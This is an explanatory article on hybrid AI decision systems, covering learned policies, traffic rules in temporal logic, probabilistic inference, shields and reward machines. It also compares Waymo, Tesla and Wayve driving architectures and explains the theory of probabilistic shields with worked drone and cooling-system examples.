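# Hybrid AI decision systems: how learned policies, rules and probabilistic reasoning are combined, and how their behaviour is checked

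## What is a hybrid decision system made of?

A hybrid decision system is a computer system that chooses its actions by combining a policy produced by machine learning with rules written by people, a calculation of how probable the relevant facts are, or both. Much of the research concerns driving, so a car is a convenient example.

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a crossing with a traffic light. One neural network, the policy, takes in the car's situation and proposes an action, such as holding speed. A second network uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the light is red and the probability that something is in the way. An engineer has also written a rule that the car must brake if the light is red or the crossing is blocked. If the policy proposes holding speed and the second network gives a probability of 0.86 that the light is red, the builders need a way to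 combine the proposal, the probability and the rule into one action. They can examine each part separately, but how much that tells them about the car's behaviour depends on how they joined the parts.

### The policy

Policies of this kind usually come from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's speed, its distance from the stop line and the colour of the light. An action is something the car can do next, such as accelerate, hold its speed or brake. The policy is a function that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. After each action, the training program issues a reward, a number that is high for outcomes the designer wants and low or negative for others. Over many trials, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually giving later rewards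 somewhat less weight than early ones.

The standard model of this setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a delivery drone on a city grid. When the drone steers north, it moves one cell north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it diagonally. From one cell, this diagonal push sends the drone into a building.

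"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. This assumption fails if the state at the crossing includes the colour of the light but not how long it has been yellow, because the chance of red in the next second depends on that duration. The designer can add a timer to the state or accept that the model is wrong in this respect.

### The rules

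The simplest rules have an if-then form. *SafeAuto* (2025), a driving system that uses multimodal foundation models, includes the rule that if the light is solid red, the car does not accelerate, pass on the left or yield. Taken alone, this rule allows a car to drive through the red light at constant speed, which is presumably unintended.

Many traffic rules also concern the order of events, and for these researchers use temporal logic. Linear temporal logic, the version in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if-then": always, eventually, next and until. "Never enter the crossing on red" becomes

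always (red → not enter).

This is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. If the car violates it, it does so at a definite moment, and a recording up to that moment is enough to prove the violation. No finite recording can disprove a statement like "the car eventually gets across", because the car might still cross later. Designers usually want both kinds of property, since a car that stays in the garage satisfies the safety property but never gets across.

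A missing pair of brackets can change what a rule means. *RepV* (2025), a method for verifying plans, has a red-light rule that reads, in words, "always red light → next (not move forward and not turn left)". It doesn't prohibit right turns on red. Because no brackets enclose the whole if-then statement, "always" applies only to "red light" by the usual conventions, so the rule restricts a driver only if the light stays red for ever. A human reader will see at once that the rule is meant to apply whenever the light is red, but a program that checks plans against it uses the formula as written.

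Rules can also be ranked, and compliance with them can be measured by degree. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to put traffic law into logic, including versions that add time limits or measure by how much a car met or missed a requirement. It also describes "rulebooks", which rank rules in an order of priority that someone has to choose. With a suitable order, a car may cross a lane marking if that is the only way to avoid hitting something.

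### The probabilities

The braking rule applies if the light is red, and the car has only a camera image to go on. Probabilistic inference fills the gap. Its basic notion is conditional probability, the probability of A given B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Bayesian updating revises a probability when evidence arrives. Suppose that 40 of every 100 cars reach the crossing while the light is red, and that a detector reports "red" for 90% of red lights and, wrongly, for 10% of the others. For every 100 cars, it will report "red" for 36 of the 40 red lights and 6 of the 60 others. Since 36 of those 42 reports are right, one "red" report raises the probability that the light is red from 0.40 to 36/42, or about 0.86. A second "red" report raises it to about 0.98 if the detector's errors are independent from one image to the next, which they probably are not when the sun is low behind the light.

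A neural network typically outputs a figure like 0.86 directly, without anyone writing down the starting probability or the error rates. To find out how far to trust the figure, someone has to compare many such figures with how often the light was red.

The same arithmetic works for actions. In a driving example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023), an obstacle is ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. The policy accelerates with probability 0.5. The car therefore accelerates and stays safe with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.14. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.28, the probability that the car stays safe given that it accelerates.

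### Four ways of joining the parts

One option is to put the rules between the policy and the pedals, so that the rules determine the action when the two conflict. The policy proposes an action, and a component called a shield blocks it, replaces it or makes it less likely if it violates the specification. At the crossing, the policy proposes holding speed, the light counts as red, and the shield sends "brake" instead. Könighofer and colleagues also describe a variant in which the shield lists the safe actions in advance and the learned policy chooses among them.

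Builders can also use inference to supply facts to the rules. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) give the example of an alarm that must go off if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One network estimates the probability of a burglary from video, another estimates the probability of an earthquake from a seismic sensor, and the rule combines the two. The braking rule also joins two conditions with "or". If the probability of a red light is 0.86, the probability of an obstacle is 0.10, and the two are independent, then the probability of neither is 0.14 × 0.90 = 0.126, so the probability that the car should brake is 0.874. Probabilistic logic programs, which are sets of rules whose facts carry probabilities, automate such calculations.

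In such a design, the final decision formally depends on the rule and on whatever threshold the builders chose for acting on the figure of 0.874. In practice, the networks' figures determine what the car does, because they change from one crossing to the next while the rule and the threshold stay the same.

A third option is to use the rules only in training, to shape the reward. The usual tool is a reward machine, a small diagram of stages connected by arrows that tracks progress through a task and sets the reward accordingly. In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a simulated agent fetches coffee for an office. Picking up the coffee moves the machine to its next stage, and reaching the office from that stage earns a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration at any point ends the attempt with no reward. Reaching the office can earn 1 or 0 depending on whether the agent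 has already picked up the coffee, which an ordinary MDP over the agent's locations does not allow. Including the machine's current stage in the state solves this. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as holding just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again, and standard learning algorithms then work. Such a machine can record that the agent has been somewhere, but it cannot keep an unbounded count of the visits.

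At the crossing, a reward machine could reward the car for getting across only if it had waited for green. The machine would need a detector for "green", and any detector error would make the reward wrong too. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, note that work on learning reward machines from experience tends to assume noise-free detectors, which are hard to obtain.

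When the rules act through the reward, the policy has the last word. The machine may go on tracking stages after training, but it has no means of stopping an action. Nor does a heavy penalty amount to a prohibition. If a collision costs 100 points and happens once in a thousand dashes through the crossing, it costs 0.1 points per dash on average, and a policy that gains 0.2 points by arriving sooner will dash. Derkinderen and colleagues draw a similar line for networks in general. A rule in the training objective is a soft bias that the trained network may still violate, whereas a rule in the architecture holds by construction. (It holds for whatever facts the networks supply, right or wrong.)

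Some systems combine components in two of these ways at once. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car with a four-stage reward machine that rewards speed while the car keeps safe distances and gives no reward otherwise. They also wrote a table of permitted actions for each of the 16 possible results of four distance checks. If a network selects an action that the table rules out, another network that lacks that action selects one instead, and this repeats until the table permits the selected action.

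The table therefore has final control over the car's action. When all four distance checks fail, it marks only holding speed as safe, though this is better described as a fallback for when no acceptable action exists. The simulator gives the car the true positions of the other vehicles, so the system combines learning and rules but does no inference about uncertain facts. The experiments therefore cannot show how well the table would work if a camera misjudged those positions.

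The tightest way to combine the parts is to compile them into one differentiable computation, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in any of the networks' parameters would change the result. Training can use this to improve all the networks together. Yang and colleagues put the policy's action probabilities, a network's obstacle probabilities and the safety rules into a single program, then use it to calculate new action probabilities conditional on the outcome being safe. Actions safer than the policy's average become more likely and the others less likely, so accelerating, which has a 0.28 probability of being safe, loses probability to safer actions.

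No single part makes the final decision in this arrangement. The car draws its action from the blended probabilities, so a dangerous action usually becomes less likely but not impossible. During training, corrections can now pass back through the rules into the networks. A penalty for unsafe driving can therefore change the policy, as intended, but it can also change the network that is supposed to detect obstacles.

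### Words for checking

Verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification for every input or behaviour in a stated set. Testing means running the system on chosen cases and comparing its behaviour with the expected behaviour. In an audit, someone, often an outsider, examines records to establish what the system did and whether that met the requirements. Accountability concerns which people or organisations must explain a decision and which bear the consequences if it was wrong.

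Even at one crossing, an engineer might prove that the shield always brakes when the input "red" is true, while nobody has tested how often the camera network sets that input correctly.

### Relation to neurosymbolic AI

Most of the designs above are also called neurosymbolic AI, the broad field that combines neural networks with symbols and logic. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems without a generally accepted formal definition, and propose one. In their account, a system has a logical part, which picks out the situations that satisfy a formula, and a belief part, which gives each situation a weight. Inference multiplies the two parts' values for each situation and adds up the results. In the braking example, three of the four combinations of "red" and "obstacle" satisfy the rule, and their probabilities add up to 0.874.

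Others define hybrid systems by how the parts connect. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, counts a system as neurosymbolic only if symbols with a defined meaning take a direct part in learning or inference. A language model that only looks things up with a search tool does not qualify. The survey distinguishes nine kinds of connection, including constraints in training, enforcement when the system runs, and workflows in which people audit and revise explicit records. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, by Acharya, Raza and colleagues (2023), covers the branch closest to the crossing example and sorts it by whether the network assists the symbolic part, the symbolic part assists the network, or the two alternate.

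Hybrid decision systems only partly overlap with neurosymbolic AI. A neural network and a logic program that together label photographs are neurosymbolic, but they are not a hybrid decision system because they do not choose actions. A learned driving policy that relies on Bayesian estimates of where other cars are, with no explicit rules, is a hybrid decision system, but Mättas and colleagues would probably exclude it from the field.

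## Why do builders mix learned policies, rules and probabilities?

Builders combine policies, rules and probabilities because each has a weakness that another can partly make up for.

A learned policy can act sensibly in situations that nobody listed in advance. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a conference talk, the head of Tesla's AI team, Ashok Elluswamy, showed a car waiting for chickens to cross the road, including one straggler. He said this behaviour emerged from training on a lot of data. But behaving well in many situations doesn't guarantee that a policy will behave well in the next one. When it does go wrong, engineers can't fix it by correcting a line of code. They have to gather examples, retrain the policy and check that the retraining hasn't made something else worse.

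Rules are easier to read and change than learned policies. If a city closes a street to cars, an engineer can add a rule the same day, just as a bank can block a newly discovered scam without retraining its fraud model. But rules cover only the cases their authors thought of. Elluswamy gives the example of a giant puddle in the car's lane. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would send the car through the water, even when the oncoming lane is visibly clear for a long way. An engineer could write an exception for puddles, but it would have to specify how big the puddle must be and how far ahead the road must be clear, and the next odd obstacle would need its own exception.

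Probabilistic inference can weigh uncertain facts, as in the calculation that gave a 0.874 probability that the car should brake. But it needs a model, so someone has to estimate how often the light is red and how often the detector errs, and decide which facts are independent. Inference can also be slow, because twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million possible combinations and forty have about a trillion. Some methods can often avoid going through every combination, but they don't always work, and a car has only a fraction of a second to respond.

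### Cooling two buildings

Controlling air conditioning is simpler than driving, and engineers have published more detail about it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tested in two working commercial buildings. The system controlled the chiller plant, the machinery that produces cold water for the air conditioning.

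Hand-written rules normally control such a cooling plant, setting when each machine runs and its target temperature. Writing rules that are efficient in all conditions is hard, because the best settings depend on the weather and the demand for cooling, and change as the equipment changes. A physics-based model could predict the effect of each setting, but engineers would have to build, validate and maintain one for every building. Luo and colleagues instead trained neural networks on sensor records from the buildings.

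Every five minutes, the system takes in 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings:

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings, all within fixed limits.
2. For each combination, a group of networks predicts the energy use and 24 other quantities that have limits of their own.
3. It discards the combinations that might break one of those limits.
4. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, allowing for uncertainty, but sometimes tries a less certain one to learn from the result.
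5. The building's management system runs its own safety checks and can change the action before passing it to the equipment.

In the third step, a combination survives only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where u is the limit, μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and α sets how cautious the system is. Suppose that some water temperature must stay below 8.0 °C and that α is 2. Two combinations both have an average prediction of 7.4 °C. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other, the first counts as 7.8 and survives, while the second counts as 8.2 and drops out. The system is therefore more careful where its networks disagree.

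The software can guarantee the limits on the settings because it chooses the settings itself. Luo and colleagues found that they couldn't guarantee the other 24 limits, which apply to future sensor readings, so they designed the system to meet them if its predictions are correct. They made manual adjustments where necessary. The margin doesn't fully protect against wrong predictions, because networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake.

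The system used about 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controllers at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also reports that the system stayed within the comfort limits about as often as the controllers it replaced. The survey treats the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, which seems right.

A more recent system puts the limits into the reward. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on past records from a commercial data centre, then let it control the fans and water valves in the server rooms. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower cuts its power use by about 27%. The reward includes a penalty that is tiny while the air is well below the temperature threshold and grows steadily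 above it. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the policy cut the cooling system's energy use by 14–21% without breaking any safety or operating limit.

That is a good record for a method that in principle lets the policy accept an overheated aisle in exchange for a lower energy bill. But 2,000 hours is only about twelve weeks, which may not have included a rare event such as a heatwave or equipment failure. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, gives two reasons for keeping a check outside the policy. First, learned cooling controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed. Second, a controller that corrected the policy's actions after they were chosen had far fewer temperature violations than controllers that relied on reward penalties, although some of the improvement may have come from its initial training, in which it imitated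 existing behaviour.

### Waymo's learned driver and its validation layer

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the same reason to check its policy, but much less time to do it. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Two Waymo blog posts about the cars' software describe the learned driver in useful detail but are much vaguer about the check.

The first, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), describes the Waymo Foundation Model, a large neural network with three main parts. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) for quick reactions. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the model can signal that the car should turn around or take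 another route. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, or planned paths, for the car.

Waymo trains these parts together so that it can use errors in the final output to correct all of them. It also uses reinforcement learning in a simulator. The full networks are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour.

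The parts communicate mainly through embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that get their meaning from training and that people cannot read directly. But the model also produces structured outputs, such as objects, their attributes and a map of the road's layout. These make some checks much easier. If the output includes a cyclist 12 metres ahead, an ordinary program can calculate whether a planned path would hit the cyclist. Engineers can also test the structured outputs separately by comparing them with what was really on the road.

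The car then passes its planned trajectories to a separate onboard validation layer. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes this layer as an AI-based safety system that checks every trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer uses "techniques like Reinforcement Learning" and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

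The layer is therefore not a list of rules attached to a neural network. At the start of July 2026, Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, a republished Reuters report, described Waymo as combining end-to-end AI with a conventional rules-based approach built from code and maps. Both descriptions could be true if, for example, a learned component judges the trajectories partly by fixed limits. Waymo hasn't explained how the two fit together.

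Waymo does not disclose in either post which traffic laws the layer covers, how it represents them, or whether a learned component can overrule a fixed limit. It also does not give the layer's rejection rate or false-alarm rate, or explain what the car does when the layer rejects a trajectory. It is also unclear how the check accounts for uncertainty about other road users. The layer sits where a shield would, but without these details outsiders cannot tell whether it is a shield in the sense of a component computed from a specification.

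It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but the world decoder that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo doesn't say whether the layer detects pedestrians itself or relies on the driver's own list of objects. If it relies on that list, a pedestrian missing from the list will also be missing from the check. A layer with its own way of detecting pedestrians would catch some of these errors.

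Waymo says it chose this design partly to make maintenance easier. Its early cars used many small models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for noticing a green light, an approach it now dismisses as "modular spaghetti". At the other extreme, a single network that turns raw images into steering commands makes it hard to understand how it reaches decisions. *Introducing EMMA* (2024) presented a similar Waymo research model, which went from camera images to planned paths, and the company listed verifying the intermediate steps among the remaining problems. Waymo also says that vision-language models react too slowly to control the car in real time, so it gives them an advisory role.

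According to a Nikkei Business report on the *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit* (2026), Nvidia's design runs a conventional driving system and a learned reasoning model side by side. Each produces a trajectory, and an "arbitration" layer chooses between them.

### The case for learning everything

Tesla and the London company Wayve think this kind of structure is mostly a hindrance. They train one large network to turn sensor data into driving decisions, an approach known as end-to-end driving.

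One reason builders give is that people can't write down what they want from a driver. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy said that Tesla used to favour explicit modules because they were much easier to debug, but found human values very hard to put into code. Even ordinary braking is hard to specify, because passengers find late braking uncomfortable and early braking slow, and the right balance changes with the speed and the situation.

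A second argument is that information can be lost between modules. Suppose a perception module assigns a 60% probability to a shape being a pedestrian but can only pass on "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The planning module then has no measure of the uncertainty. Elluswamy accepts that modules could pass on probabilities instead, but doesn't think this works very well in practice. A single network can carry the information through to the final decision without anyone choosing a format for it. Elluswamy also argues that a single network's response time is more predictable because it avoids the branching calculations of conventional software.

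Unusual cases matter most for safety. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" when something hard to predict happens. Human drivers stay safe, Badrinarayanan said, by becoming more cautious when they don't know what comes next. Builders hope a network can learn this general habit, which is hard to express as a rule about any particular event.

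One argument against hybrid systems comes from the history of AI. In Sequoia Capital's November 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said that learned systems had already outdone hand-coded ones in language and games, and that driving was going the same way. Researchers often call this the "Bitter Lesson", the idea that simple methods that use more data and computing power tend to overtake methods that build in human knowledge. On this view, a hand-written safety layer may help today but hold the system back later, because it will block good manoeuvres that its designers didn't foresee. Kendall said that combining a rules-based system with a learned one often gets "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity.

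Kendall also considers it naive to demand that engineers be able to trace every decision of a complex intelligent machine to a single cause. Elluswamy answers the black-box objection by pointing out that Tesla's network can also output detected vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, or a plain-language explanation of a decision. Engineers can use these outputs to find out what the network misinterpreted.

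Such outputs are useful for debugging, but they don't show that the driving decision depended on them. A network's output could indicate that the road is blocked while the network still steers straight ahead. Waymo's structured outputs have the same weakness when used as explanations, because its planner uses embeddings in addition to those outputs. Their advantage is that a separate component can check the planned path against them and reject the path if they conflict.

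The two camps are more alike than their marketing suggests. Waymo also trains its driver end to end, relies on scaling, and complains about "brittle human priors". Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained, so an end-to-end system can still have modules. Kendall concedes that Wayve can't just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear, and he wants an architecture that is safe by design but still fully learned. Understanding AI's newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but reports finding no details about it. The main remaining dispute is whether the learned driver needs a separate check that can overrule it.

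### What evidence each side offers

Both sides have good evidence that their cars can drive, and very little about what a separate check contributes.

Elluswamy says that over more than 10 billion miles, driving with Tesla's software has been twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on. A human presumably supervised most of those miles, so the figure measures the driver and the software together. People may also use the software on easier trips. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas, which run unsupervised, are more direct evidence for the learned policy. Elluswamy also showed videos of cars handling fog and narrow mountain roads in China, and said that Tesla had used no Chinese data for the first version it released there. The videos are impressive evidence of generalisation, although Tesla chose which ones to show.

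Wayve's evidence is mainly about how fast its system adapts. According to Kendall, journalists were riding in a Nissan with Wayve's software in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there. *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (Dickmann, 2025) is an outside engineer's account of a test ride in Germany, taken at Wayve's invitation. In a narrow old-town street, the car slowed early for an oncoming van, kept right and made a tight left turn without trouble, using no lidar. There was no heavy rain, snow or low sun that morning, and a human driver was responsible throughout. Dickmann expects the hardest questions for end-to-end systems to be about safety cases and explainability. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls Wayve's system the "most advanced" but also finds it difficult to see how it makes decisions. When Wayve (2026) and Uber launched rides in London that September, the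 service was still supervised.

Waymo's cars have done far more driving with nobody at the wheel than Tesla's. But the two companies' cars also differ in their sensors and maps, so Waymo's record doesn't show how much the validation layer matters. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said the company had found that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has tried both approaches, so its view is relevant, but the claim came without figures, and, as Axios points out, the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its head start. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other."

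A fairer test would run the same learned driver through the same situations with and without the validation layer, then count the crashes the layer prevented and the good manoeuvres it blocked. Waymo already simulates tens of billions of miles, so it could probably run this test, but neither of its posts includes one.

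## How do rules block unsafe actions by a learned policy?

Waymo hasn't said how its validation layer decides which trajectories to reject, but researchers have published complete methods for building shields. A shield has to block actions that cause no immediate harm but make an accident unavoidable. For example, a car doing 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) needs 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it is ten metres from a blocked crossing and has no room to swerve, it can't avoid a collision. The shield therefore has to intervene while the car can still stop, because a rule that forbids only the collision would act too late.

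In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) apply shielding, an idea from the design of other control software, to learned policies. They compute a shield in advance from a specification and a simplified model of the environment, called the safety model. The shield must prevent every violation of the specification and should interfere only when an action could lead to one.

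### Working backwards on the drone grid

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the computation with a delivery drone on a city grid. The grid's columns are numbered from west to east, and its rows are lettered from south to north. The wind blows from the southwest, so a drone that steers north or east may end up one cell to the northeast instead.

The engineer first writes the safety property, which here is that the drone never hits a building. Some properties depend on the past. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. For such properties, the engineer adds a timer or other small memory to the state, so that the property becomes a list of forbidden states.

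The engineer then builds the safety model, which includes the cells, the buildings and the wind but leaves out anything that doesn't affect collisions, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. For a shield with an absolute guarantee, the engineer also leaves out the probabilities and assumes the wind always produces the worst possible outcome.

The engineer then marks the unsafe states and works backwards from them. Suppose a building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C, the air north of it is clear, and the drone can fly only north or east.

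| Drone's cell | Flying north leads to | Flying east leads to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | 4B or 5B (building) | 5A or 5B (building) | Dangerous, first pass |
| 4B | 4C or 5C (building) | 5B or 5C (building) | Dangerous, first pass |
| 3A | 3B or 4B | 4A or 4B | Dangerous, second pass |
| 3B | 3C or 4C | 4B or 4C | Safe, but only north is allowed |
| 2A | 2B or 3B | 3A or 3B | Safe, but only north is allowed |

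A cell is dangerous if, whichever action the drone takes, the wind can push it into a building or into a cell already marked as dangerous. The first pass marks 4A and 4B. The second adds 3A, because the wind can turn either action into a move to 4B. The third adds nothing, so the computation stops. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie outside the dangerous set. In 2A it therefore blocks east, although the building is still three columns away. Every safe cell has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another safe cell, so a drone that starts in a safe cell never hits the building. The guarantee holds for any policy, even a badly trained or random one, as long as the model is right.

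### Before or after the policy

A pre-shield lists the safe actions before the policy chooses, and a post-shield corrects the policy's choice if it is unsafe. For a drone in 2A, a pre-shield allows only north. If the policy chooses east, a post-shield sends "north" to the motors instead.

Both versions can use the same set of safe actions and give the same guarantee. The main practical difference is who picks the alternative. A pre-shield leaves the choice to the policy, which has learned which actions help with the task, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield is easier to attach, since it only overwrites the output, but its designer has to decide what to substitute. If the policy ranks its actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. (The placement also affects learning, because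 a policy may receive a reward for an action it didn't choose.)

### Allowing a little risk

An absolute shield makes no distinction between rare gusts and everyday breezes, so in a windy enough city it might classify every cell as dangerous and leave the drone on the ground. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe probabilistic shields. Such a shield allows an action if, by acting as safely as possible afterwards, the drone can keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at or below ε. The limit is needed because even a tiny risk per step adds up to near certainty over an endless flight. Designers might set h to the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

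The calculation again works backwards. If x(s, h) is the lowest achievable probability of a crash within h steps of state s, then

x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1),

where s′ runs over the possible next states. A building has x = 1, and any other cell has x = 0 when no steps remain.

Suppose the wind diverts the drone 5% of the time and h is 3. In cell 3A, which the absolute shield marked as dangerous, flying north usually leads to 3B, where the drone can avoid all further risk. With probability 0.05 it leads to 4B instead, where even the safest action has a 0.05 probability of a crash. The risk of flying north is therefore 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Flying east usually leads to 4A, where the drone has to make two moves alongside the building, with a combined risk of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. Including the 0.05 probability of landing in 4B, the risk of flying east is 0.95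 × 0.0975 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.095. If ε is 0.05, the shield allows north and blocks east.

### Why the limit can fail over a whole run

It is tempting to read ε as a limit on the risk of the whole flight, but it isn't one. Suppose that action B causes a crash 6% of the time, action A is harmless, and the limit is 10% over four steps. When the policy first proposes B, the shield allows it, because the drone could follow it with A every time and keep the total risk at 6%. If the drone survives and the policy proposes B again, the same reasoning applies, because the calculation starts afresh from the current state. The shield ends up allowing B at all four steps, and the probability of a crash is

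1 − 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.22,

more than double the limit. Each decision was acceptable on the assumption that the policy would behave safely afterwards, which it never did.

Könighofer and colleagues use a similar thought experiment to compare the alternatives. The shield could forbid B, but in other environments this can block every action even though safe policies exist. It could instead allow B only if the drone hasn't used it before. That keeps the risk within the limit, but such shields are hard to compute, and they still count risks the drone has already survived. They prefer the simple shield that allows B each time, but acknowledge its drawback.

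Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that some such compromise is unavoidable. To illustrate their argument, suppose the wind carries a drone into one of two courtyards, each with probability one half. Each courtyard has a safe exit and an exit that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash over the whole flight must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one courtyard meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both crashes every time.

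Suppose the drone is in the east courtyard and the policy proposes the fatal exit. If the shield blocks that exit, it may interfere with an acceptable policy. If the shield allows it, it must block the fatal exit in the west, which interferes with the policy that takes only the western one. This conflict arises because the limit concerns all the flights that could have happened, but the shield observes only one. No shield of this kind can guarantee the limit without interfering with at least one acceptable policy.

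Heck and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding in advance which risks to allow. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through recorded decisions and permit each one if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. They can do this offline, using existing logs, or online, between runs. They tested the shields on several simulated tasks, including drone delivery. The table shows the results, with a limit of 20%, for a policy trained to deliver packages without regard to safety.

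| Shield | Probability of harm | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical (safest actions only) | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| Step-by-step risk limit | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built offline | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The step-by-step shield never blocked an action on this task, because it blocks an action only if that action alone raises the risk by more than a set amount, and no single action did. The shields built from recorded decisions kept to the limit while allowing far more actions than the classical shield. But they need more computing power and memory, and the online shield made about 700 checks per second on this task, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield. They also become permissive only after collecting many decisions, and an online shield blocks a risky choice the first time it comes up, even if the choice would be acceptable.

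Another solution is to make the policy specify how it will allocate its permitted risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the state and keeps a strict bound throughout learning if the safety-relevant probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a running "violation budget". At each step, the policy chooses an action and assigns a budget to every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and a crash uses up a budget of 1.

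With a starting budget of 0.10, using B once leaves a budget v that satisfies

0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × v ≤ 0.10,

so v is at most about 0.043. B needs 0.06, so the shield won't allow it for certain a second time. (The policy could still choose B at random with a probability of about 0.7, which brings the total risk to exactly 10%.) Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their shield keeps to the limit and also admits every safe policy. This seems to contradict the result of Heck and colleagues, but their theorem is about shields that see only the past and the proposed action. In the courtyard story, a budget of 1 for the east and 0 for the west tells the shield what the policy intends to do in the courtyard it never reached.

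### Two demonstrations

Könighofer and colleagues tested both kinds of guarantee on simulated drones, using pre-shields. In one test, the drone had to deliver packages while avoiding buildings and another drone. For the shield, they modelled the other drone as trying to cause a collision. Training rewarded deliveries and penalised collisions, with a small penalty for each step. Averaged over five training runs, the drone without a shield collided many times before it learned to avoid the other drone. The shielded drone never collided, and it reached a similar reward in much less time.

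In the other test, the wind direction varied from cell to cell, and the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The shields looked 20 steps ahead, with ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With ε at 0, it took a long detour. Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes, but the drone earned more reward with either of the shields that allowed some risk than with no shield or the strictest one.

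These results show that the method works when the model fits the environment, which is easy to arrange in a small simulated grid. The crash counts in the wind test are totals over all of training, so they don't show whether the risk of a single flight stayed below ε.

### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

Engineers overrode untrusted controllers before anyone shielded a learned policy. The Simplex architecture, which they first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines, has three parts. A high-performance controller with no guarantee normally runs the machine. A simpler controller, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, is the backup. A monitor switches to the simpler controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover.

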